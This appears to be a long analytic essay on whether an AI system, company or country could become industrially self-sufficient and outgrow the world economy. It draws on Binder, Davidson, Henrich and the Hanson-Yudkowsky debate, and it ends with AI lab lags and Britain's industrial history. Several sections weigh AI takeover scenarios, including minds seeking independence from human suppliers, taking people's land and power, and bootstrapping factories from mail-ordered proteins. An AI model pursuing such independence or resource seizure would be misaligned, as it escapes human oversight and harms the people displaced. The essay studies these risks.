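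That limit would come in the third stage, when very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines. Biology shows only that something with a brain can multiply that fast, not that engineers could design such a thing or that it could rebuild an industrial economy. Forethought calls its note rough. The third stage is unnecessary for Vinge's argument, since ordinary robot factories would be enough to free machines from human suppliers.

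### Work that only people can do

The most obvious objection is that robots may be unable to do some tasks. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by then.

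His reply assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. If one worker in 20 already does those tasks and only a tenth of the others could learn them, output could not triple before workers ran short. The reply also addresses growth rather than independence from human workers. An economy 20 times its present size that still needed people for one task in 20 would employ as many people as today, and it would stop if they stopped working.

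Some of what workers know is not written down. An input-output table records how many dollars' worth of brick a steelworks bought, but not how to line a furnace so that the lining doesn't crack. Data about physical tasks are also expensive to gather, which is one reason Forethought expects AI to automate those tasks later than office work.

Recording millions of people at work during the first stage might solve this problem. But they would have to agree to wear the cameras, and some would realise they were training their replacements. The recordings would also reveal less about rare emergencies than about daily routines. AI could rediscover lost techniques through experiments, but a group that had already cut itself off would have to do this while its equipment was wearing out.

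### Parts, ores and permits

Binder's calculation measures closure in dollars, so it can overlook a missing part. It treats the economy as closed and therefore counts an imported lithography machine as something American machinery makers could produce, though only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Data centres may be only 0.5% of output, but without advanced chips they could not direct the robots that produce the rest. The vitamin parts in the lunar factory were also a small share of its mass.

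A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the equipment needed and that higher spending could make up for long waits. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail and that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden limit. Another reader suggested that production of less advanced chips would be much easier to expand. That could be enough if robots could run on older chips, though they would use more electricity for the same work.

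In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the economist Samuel Hammond criticizes some forecasts of explosive growth for relying on models in which output rises in proportion to capital, with no diminishing returns. His criticism is not aimed at Binder's forecast in particular, but Binder's equation has the same property, because doubling every industry doubles its output. This assumption is fair for factories, since a second factory can be as good as the first, but less reasonable for mines, because companies dig the best ore first.

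Binder tested the effect of poorer ores. Miners in 1900 dug copper ore that was about 2% metal, and the average is now about 0.5%. In an economy ten times the present size, the ore might be as poor as 0.15%, and mining it would take about 3.3 times as much equipment for each ton of copper. But mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful.

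Averages may again hide shortages of particular materials. Binder's model groups gold and silver with iron, so it would not show a shortage of either. Electronics needs gold, and another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy.

Oil would run short sooner. Making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Binder finds that an electrified economy would double in about 1.4 years with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further, though he sees no reason they would stop it.

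Permits and waiting lists are a more immediate obstacle. Binder's fastest estimates assume that AGI removes all regulatory delay, and they exclude manufacturers' backlogs on the grounds that a queue is not part of construction time. Excluding backlogs makes sense for an economy that can build more turbine factories, but a group starting today would still have to join the queue. In the toy economy, a five-year wait for every new machine would lengthen the doubling time from one year to about four, and a ten-year wait to more than six. Even with the ten-year wait, the economy would grow by about 11% a year.

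Binder also argues that strict rules in one place would push construction to another. If one American state restricted robots, its neighbours would gain the investment, and the same would happen between countries. A group with no territory would need only one willing government, but would depend on that government at least until the group could defend its factories.

### Possible, but how likely?

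A calculation of the maximum growth rate does not show that anyone will choose it. The person who posted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on a discussion forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. One reader of the technical series asked who would buy all the goods, since people who stayed in control would not want a new car every other day. In an article, Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or three to four doublings. Growth beyond that would need some other motive, such as an arms race.

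Minds seeking independence would have such a motive, and they would not need to maximise growth, because they could stop expanding once they had a secure supply of chips and power. But they would need closure, which Binder assumes.

Binder's calculation also depends on AGI. In August 2026 he wrote that existing systems were not close to it and that he had failed to automate his own job. In his technical series, he accepts that economists who expect slow growth may be right, but argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. If so, the disagreement is about what AI and robots will be able to do, which no one can determine from input-output tables.

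Binder expects AGI to master physical work mainly because doing every remote job would already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them, so he concludes that robots mainly lack a competent controller. These uses are good evidence that hardware can do some skilled work. But people used remote control only where they could not be present, and surgery takes place in a prepared room with staff nearby to fix the equipment. Neither use shows that the same machines could maintain a mine for ten years without anyone visiting.

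Doubts about robots count against Vinge's reply, but doubts about whether AGI will arrive do not, because he was discussing minds that were superhuman by definition. An AI system could be far better than any person at mathematics and chip design but still have to hire people because its robots were too clumsy to repair a pump.

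## How large must a self-sufficient technological group be?

An AI system with capable robots would still need to know how to make everything it used. Anders Sandberg raised this problem in his 1998 comment on Vinge. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a new project may need experts from many fields. A small group won't have all of them, so it will find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in every area. If it hires the missing experts, it is no longer small. Sandberg thought the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was probably somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

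He did not explain how he reached this range of perhaps a million to several billion people. The physicist César Hidalgo has since given the name "personbyte" to the limit behind the argument, the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold. A product that requires more than one personbyte requires a team. The idea explains why there must be a minimum size, but not what that size is.

The minimum population is hard to estimate, even roughly. Binder's tables divide the American economy into about 400 industries. Suppose each industry needs 25 specialties, making 10,000 in all, and each specialty needs 1,000 practitioners to survive retirements and accidents. The economy then needs 10 million specialists, which means a population of about 20 million if half of the people do such work. The required population falls to 2 million if 100 practitioners per specialty are enough, and rises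 to 200 million if 10,000 are needed. All of these inputs are guesses, and the least familiar is the number of people needed to preserve a skill.

### How isolated groups lose skills

Tasmania offers some evidence on that number. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had apparently once had some of those other tools but lost them. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

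The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained such losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies turn out worse than the original, typically by an amount α. But the results vary, by an amount β, and a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or experiment. The larger the group, the further its best member is likely to be above the average, and the next generation copies that person. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

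−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The skill therefore improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if N is smaller. A skill that is hard to copy has a high ratio of α to β. The skill needs about 620 learners if the ratio is 7, about 1,700 if it is 8, and about 4,600 if it is 9.

To apply the model, Henrich began with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Because men and women did different work and children did not yet practice these skills, about 1,000 people were learning any one skill. Leaving out older people, who seldom take up new practices, reduced this to 800. In a group of that size, a skill with a ratio of 7 slowly improves, as Tasmanian stone tools did, while a skill with a ratio of 8 decays. Henrich contrasts Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, where foragers in a similar climate kept their bows, nets and sewn canoes. These foragers were at least twice as numerous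 as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the result depends on learners copying the best practitioner. If people copy only a parent, or do whatever is most common, group size has no consistent effect on skill. Henrich had shown that learning mostly from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, as long as people sometimes copy the best practitioner. The dispute is therefore over whether people do this, and Vaesen and his colleagues find little evidence of it in most field studies of small societies. They add that a group can make up for losing its most gifted members by practising more. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters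 much less if complexity is defined by how heavily a technology's parts depend on each other, rather than by how hard the technology is to copy.

Direct tests of the link between population and technology have produced mixed results. In 40 small farming and herding societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts, according to *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support a population effect. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population density did. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that critics have also found small populations that maintain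 very complex technologies.

In an experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when each person had a single example to learn from. Seeing more examples may have overloaded people's memories.

None of this establishes a minimum population for a society that makes microchips. Henrich's model concerns skills that people learn by watching each other, but engineers can also learn from manuals written decades ago. The model is most relevant to manufacturing skills that nobody has written down, such as judging by eye whether a furnace lining will hold. A group's contact with outsiders may also matter more than its own size, since a group of 800 that can visit a group of 10,000 has many more people to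 copy than its own members.

### Why a stronger group may still trade

A group that lacks a skill can buy what it needs from someone else. Even a group that does everything better than its neighbours can gain from trading with them, because working on one task leaves it less time for others. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose an AI group can produce 100 chip designs or 20 machine repairs a day, or any mixture in between. A neighbouring group of people can produce one design or 10 repairs. The AI group is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each repair it does, while the people give up only a tenth of a design. Now suppose the people do only repairs and trade four of them to the AI group for one design each.

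| | Designs per day | Repairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI group alone, half its time on each | 50 | 10 |
| People alone, half their time on each | 0.5 | 5 |
| AI group after trading | 66 | 10 |
| People after trading | 4 | 6 |

When outsiders do four of the repairs, the AI group has to do only six. These take 30% of its day and leave time for 70 designs, four of which it trades for the outside repairs. It ends up with 16 more designs than before, and the people have more of both goods.

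The gain from trade disappears if dealing with the other side takes too much time. The AI group gives one design for each repair, which it would need the time of five designs to make itself. If explaining the job and checking the result took longer than the remaining four designs, about 58 minutes, the group would do better to make the repair itself. Yudkowsky raised this objection in a 2008 online debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He thought that a mind running far faster than a person's would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to someone who would barely grasp it and would probably answer wrongly. This is a good reason to expect such minds to stop buying human advice, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop buying physical work, because anyone can see whether a pump runs, and a fast mind can do other things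 while it waits.

The argument from comparative advantage also depends on both parties surviving and keeping their resources. The people in the example need land, food and electricity. If the AI group could use these to run 16% more computers and robots, it would gain 16 more designs a day, the same number it gains from trade. If it could run more than 16% more, the resources would be worth more to it than the people's work.

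The AI group would not have to use force to get land and power. If the people living on the land rented it, their landlord could let it to the group for a higher rent. If they owned it, they could collect that rent themselves and live well without doing repairs. People's welfare would then depend more on who owns the land and the power supply than on how productive people are.

Wages would give them little protection. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group, points out that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how a person could earn more than the machine costs to run. Binder's $30,000 robot replaces about four employees. If it lasted five years, it would limit pay for the same work to about 75 cents an hour, plus the cost of power and repairs.

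*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a legal article, argues that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because both sides would then gain far more from trade than from war. In the example, this holds as long as taking the people's resources would add less than 16% to the AI group's capacity. The limit is somewhat higher if taking them would require a destructive fight. Contracts would make each side more willing to trust the other, but they would not stop the value of human repairs from falling as robots got cheaper.

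### Buying instead of building

In the same 1998 discussion as Sandberg, Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world drastically, and that it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to show clear gains in productivity. He therefore expected a lone superintelligence, or even a few, to speed up the economy only slightly. He thought millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but no sudden break with the past. He made an exception for the case where advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence.

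The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall asked in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) whether a single new AI should work on improving itself. Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working to improve the understanding of intelligence, so one more researcher of human ability, even an AI working on itself, would hardly change the rate of progress. Hall argued that the AI would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year, because it would then benefit from everybody else's research.

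The AI would benefit from building its own hardware only once it could improve that hardware as fast as the whole market did. But companies in the market would be hiring AI workers too, so the rate the AI had to match would keep rising. The AI might get better at making chips, Hall wrote, "but so will Intel". Hall concluded that any AI trying to improve alone would fall steadily further behind.

*Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) had made a similar argument about groups of every kind. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but small groups that trade are too, and they remain far ahead. Hanson suspected that futurists overrate self-sufficiency because people evolved in small tribes that made everything they used. Cheap machinery alone would not make groups self-sufficient again. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy and its physical equipment only about 5%,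 so even free equipment would leave most of the cost of manufacturing in place.

Hall and Hanson give good reasons to think that a group aiming for the fastest growth would trade. But a group that expected its suppliers to cut it off might accept slower growth in return for safety, as countries do when they subsidise farms or shipyards at home. Hall and Hanson's argument is weakest for a very large group, the opposite extreme from Hall's lone accountant. Forethought notes that a country with more than half of world output could refuse all trade and still outgrow everyone else.

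### One project against the world economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single project could grow from a tiny share of the world economy to most of it. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve each other. It sells almost none of its improvements and instead uses them to develop more tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

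The nearest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those that later made up the web. The team had a head start of many years on one of the most powerful technologies of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

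Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, gave a different explanation. Engelbart's team bought its chips and electricity, so better software could not lead to better hardware or cheaper power. A group's improvements feed back only into the work it does itself, so the more of its supply chain it absorbs, the more it can grow on its own. A group with factories able to build things from individual atoms could find materials and energy almost anywhere, and might absorb nearly the whole chain. If its researchers were also software, it would have absorbed its research as well. With minds running 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of 50 minutes would amount to nearly a year of research. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future, but used it to show how unstable competition between groups could become once they no longer needed suppliers.

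He also doubted that AI systems would trade knowledge as companies do. Systems with different designs would store what they learned in forms the others could not use, so each would find it easier to do its own thinking, and improvements would stay inside the system that made them. Human brains would be even harder to upgrade and would be left out of the process.

Hanson pointed out that factories spread over many places would make it hard for an AI to build weapons unnoticed. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could order a few proteins by mail and use them to start making its own machines, since living cells already copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed extraordinary intelligence, because a week-old computer would have to know how to turn those proteins into a physically small industry more powerful than all the rest of the world's industry.

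Each man's forecast has so far held up better on a different point. Yudkowsky thought that any program with human ability at something like biological research would also be able to learn many other jobs. Hanson expected in 1999 that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for a person in conversation. AI companies have since built general systems that can each chat, write code and prove theorems, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. But those companies still buy their chips, memory and turbines from a worldwide network of suppliers, as Hanson expected, and the mail-order factory is still speculation.

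### When one system can fill every post

Copying AI systems removes the limit that Sandberg began with. Each person needs years to master one or two fields, but a company can train one system and run as many copies as its chips allow, giving each a different job. On Binder's figures, which assume AGI, replacing Hall's 30,000 researchers would take about $98 million of data centre equipment, which many companies could afford.

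Hall considered a similar case, which he called fanciful, in which the 30,000 researchers resign in favour of 30,000 copies of an AI and their salaries pay for rented servers. With better hardware and software, the copies' output more than triples every year, and after ten years they do the work of about 5 billion people. Hall meant this as an upper limit on how fast AI could improve, and did not discuss what would happen if one company owned all the copies. Such a company would have taken over the work of an entire research field, but it would still rent its servers from others. Rival companies could run copies too, so the group's strength would depend on its share of the world's computing power instead of its headcount.

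Exact copying also changes Henrich's calculation by making both α and β zero. A skill can then survive in a group of one, but it can no longer improve through lucky copying mistakes, so the group needs another source of variety. Copies of the same system may not provide much, since they tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. If 10,000 copies had no more variety than 10 independent researchers, the ln N in Henrich's equation would be 2.3 instead of 9.2. The equation describes people learning crafts, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how a huge team could still have the weaknesses of a small one.

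OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the best evidence so far of what a large team of AI agents can do. The company moved agents to it from other famous problems within days, whereas human mathematicians would need months or years of study to change fields like that. However, mathematics requires no laboratory, and although the team had no shortage of specialists, it still built on earlier work by human mathematicians.

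A large team of copies of one AI system is also only as versatile as that system. OpenAI's agents, for example, are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving finished models. A human organisation can fill such a gap by recruiting people with the missing skill. Adding more copies won't fill it, so the group has to train the system further or buy the work from someone else.

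Equipment and experiments limit a group of copies much as they limit people. Suppose that testing a new furnace lining takes six months and the group has four furnaces. It will get eight results a year whether it has ten engineers or ten thousand. The larger team might save years by choosing better tests and learning more from each, but it would still have to heat a lining for five months to find out whether it cracks after that long.

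Copying makes unwritten know-how much easier to keep. Once one robot has learned to line a furnace, its owner can give the skill to every similar robot, and no retirement or accident need erase it. In the rough calculation at the start, one trained system would replace the 1,000 practitioners of each specialty, but the group would still have 10,000 specialties to learn. If it had to rediscover a tenth of them by trial and error, at a year each with 50 projects running at once, it would need 20 years. People who already have those skills could teach them much sooner, so a group that hoped to manage without people would have a strong reason to hire these experts first.

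## Would a leader pull away, or would others catch up?

A group that hires outside experts also teaches them things they can take elsewhere. Sandberg's 1998 comment was mostly about this kind of spread. He reasoned that the differences between groups will grow if new technology appears faster than it spreads, but that if it spreads faster, whoever starts a singularity will not have it to themselves for long.

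Technology spreads when people buy it, read about it or learn from those who already have it. Sandberg's example was the mobile phone, which Swedes in the 1980s called the "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone else owned one. By 1998 so many Swedes had one that it no longer showed status. But he warned that faster adoption is weak evidence that others will catch up if new technologies are also arriving faster. He also thought that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mainly with each other, leaving out those with nothing to exchange.

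Sandberg then asked what it would take for a "dominant technology" to give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. The technology would have to be impossible to counter, even by simple methods such as hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, able to detect attempts, and willing to use the technology even if desperate people might strike back irrationally. Sandberg doubted that superintelligence would meet these conditions, because competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone succeeded.

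### One country against the rest

Tom Davidson of Forethought asked in 2025 whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. His argument relies on hyperbolic growth, in which larger economies grow at a faster percentage rate. AGI might cause such growth by letting a country turn output into more workers. Suppose two countries neither trade with nor copy each other, and a country with starting output Y0 has output Y = Y0/(1 − kY0·t) after t years, with k = 0.01.

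| Year | Economy that starts at 2 | Economy that starts at 1 | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The smaller economy keeps growing and reaches 2, where the larger one began, in year 50. It always stays exactly 50 years behind, but the leader grows more and more in that time. In Davidson's own example, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years allow seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much.

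Davidson raised four objections to his own argument, starting with trade. Countries that trade tend to grow together, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters traded among themselves and followed the same equation, their output would grow from 3 to 30 times current American output in 30 years. American output would grow to only 1.4 times its current level, and its share of the world total would fall below 5%. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

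Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past that point, because Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 72% of world output. This comparison is generous because it starts more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, from 3% to 9%. Tripling American output relative to the rest of the world would give the United States only about half of world output.

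An alliance might already have a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, but the alliance would lose its majority if Australia left.

His second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, as in his illustration, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. But the other countries could go on trading with one another. If they lost only half of their output while the leader lost two-thirds, the two sides would be equal. Davidson argues more persuasively that a leader that could afford to break off trade might use the threat to get terms that preserved its lead, without having to carry it out.

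Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leader would pull away. Followers don't have to rediscover what the leader has found, which is partly why Japan and China could grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, an AI system that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that more thinking time improved the results. Davidson believes that even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers of a system they pay to use, a method called distillation, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

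If the United States led, its companies would have good reasons to sell AI abroad. AI can do the thinking, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. An American AI system might direct workers in Germany to build robots, and those robots could then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson can imagine that happening if a small group seized power, or if an alliance of democracies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries.

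The last objection is that a breakaway sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can do it again, and then 14 of the 26. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson answers that members of an alliance might accept the risk, share an ideology or use AI to make binding commitments, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off. The last answer is strong for a single country, but an alliance has no government above it to prevent a split. The objection is therefore most serious for alliances, which could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could.

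Davidson concludes that a country or alliance could outgrow the rest if it had more than half of world output, accepted a short-term loss, coordinated well and worked hard to block copying. He is unsure whether any would do all this.

### Can followers copy fast enough?

One commenter thought Davidson had overestimated how much copying would help followers catch up. If progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, human engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because few people would know the important secrets and human spies couldn't join teams made up of AI programs. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying just as much, since followers would have all the inventor's tools plus some clues.

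The commenter and Davidson were imagining different followers. The commenter meant countries whose AI was six months behind at a time when that lag made it nearly useless for competitive research. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected software gains to run out eventually. Followers could then get equally good AI while the leader was still building factories, which might take years.

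They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson pointed out that a supplier such as ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter suggested that the leader could buy ASML, hire its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought that even a superintelligent AI would need many months to get around ASML, which could use up most of a six-month lead. If he is right, a supplier's power over the leader depends on how far behind the runner-up is.

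A scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that a huge economy does not give a country control over others. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. One reply was that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons. That is possible, but the country would then be gaining dominance by military means rather than peacefully.

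### A single company, and resources in space

Davidson also considered whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need more buildings and equipment than everyone else combined, which he valued at about $400 trillion. A company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its stock nine times. If rivals caught up in nine months, it would have to double every month, but Davidson expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI.

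He later decided that the company's AI would be much better than AGI by the time this race began, which made success more plausible, though he would still bet against it. In one case he then thought relatively promising, the company had a six-month lead, $250 billion of equipment and an initial doubling time of a month. At that rate, its equipment would be worth only $16 trillion after six months, so growth would have to speed up a great deal within that time. The company would have one advantage over a country, because a single management could refuse every sale that helped rivals copy its technology. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

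Space could make a temporary lead permanent. If countries divided the Sun's energy in proportion to their output, the division itself would not change anyone's share. But if a country claimed 90% of that energy while it briefly had 90% of output, it could keep its lead after technology reached its limits. The others could learn everything the leader knew and copy its solar collectors, but they would still have only a tenth of the energy.

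### How far behind the best AI are its followers?

In AI, people often measure the lag by how many months ago the leaders' best system matched the followers' current best score. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell between those of two American models released in November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so it was about five months behind.

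Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. It also found that Chinese systems of every kind have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that this gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

Some tests show longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese system DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI (2026), measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

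Estimates of the lag depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train a system on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Developers also choose which results to publish. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its later Kimi K3, the system beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But it did significantly worse than the latest leading systems in the British and American institutes' own tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

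Percentages can be even more misleading. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that a Chinese system scored 81.1 and an American one 83.4. The next month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 and 65 on a different index. When the leaders score above 80 out of 100 on a test, they have little room to show how far ahead they are.

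It isn't clear whether the gap is widening. CAISI thinks it is, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis finds it fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Over a longer period, followers became quicker at matching particular systems. By SemiAnalysis' measure, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, but took only about seven months to match GPT-4o. DeepSeek released R1, its answer to o1, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

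The leaders were speeding up too. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Followers kept up with this acceleration, which supports Davidson's view that copying can speed up along with invention. But people still did most of the work at both leaders and followers. Amodei (2026), who sees this work directly as head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. It is too early to tell whether followers can match the new pace.

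A leader's advantage may grow even if others stay the same number of months behind. AI agents' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-month lead means completing tasks about twice as long, and a nine-month lead means tasks nearly six times as long. If the horizon doubled every month, the same leads would mean tasks 16 and 512 times as long.

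No single company has the monopoly that Davidson imagined. In the spring of 2026, the best released systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another on Epoch's index. That difference is well within the margin of error and less than half the average gap between open and closed models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many competitors, a discovery could spread from the company that made it in many ways.

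### Secrecy and chips

These comparisons leave out systems that companies keep to themselves. Suppose a leader uses a new system for six months before releasing it, and followers match it four months after the release. The followers appear to be four months behind but are ten months behind, unless they also have something better in private. Keeping a system private also prevents distillation, because rivals can't train on answers they never see. Companies do use new systems before releasing them, as OpenAI did with the one behind its Navier–Stokes proof.

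A follower also needs chips. A country with equally good AI but a tenth of the computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that advanced chips and memory are what hold China back, even though it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The Huawei chip's memory is also about a fifth as fast. China could make up some of the difference by using more chips, but it would have to manufacture them.

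American export controls are meant to keep this gap open. In 2026 the US government tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed new releases as a result. Tom's Hardware estimates that shortages of computing power and better defences against distillation could increase China's lag to nine months. Amodei supports chip controls, protection against theft and limits on distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

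The main US controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, are the closest anyone has come to the deliberate blocking that Davidson's argument requires. They have not stopped China from following, and Chinese systems have stayed within 14 months of the leaders since then. Without the controls, Chinese systems might have been closer or even ahead, but we can't tell from the size of the gap alone. The controls also apply to only some countries. American allies can still buy the chips, and anyone who has enough of them can download and run a Chinese model.

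A leader may also choose to slow down and use up its lead. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but he would limit any slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the leader will keep racing. If it slows down, it will let some followers catch up.

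### Britain's industrial lead

Britain pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution while relying on other countries for essential goods. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 23% in 1880. Its cotton mills imported all their fibre, about four-fifths of it from the American South by 1860. When the American Civil War interrupted the trade, Britain's cotton imports fell by more than half in two years. By the end of 1862, nearly half a million people in the cotton districts needed relief. Britain also imported about four-fifths of its wheat by 1913.

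A leader can depend heavily on others without losing its lead. Britain's suppliers wanted its goods and money, and the British navy protected the shipping routes. The cotton shortage ruined many families, but Britain found some cotton in India and Egypt and remained the world's leading manufacturer.

Britain also tried to prevent copying. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines there largely from memory. His mill began work in Rhode Island in 1790, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright built the first water-powered cotton mill in England. By 1900 the United States made 24% of the world's manufactured goods, and Britain's share had fallen to 19%.

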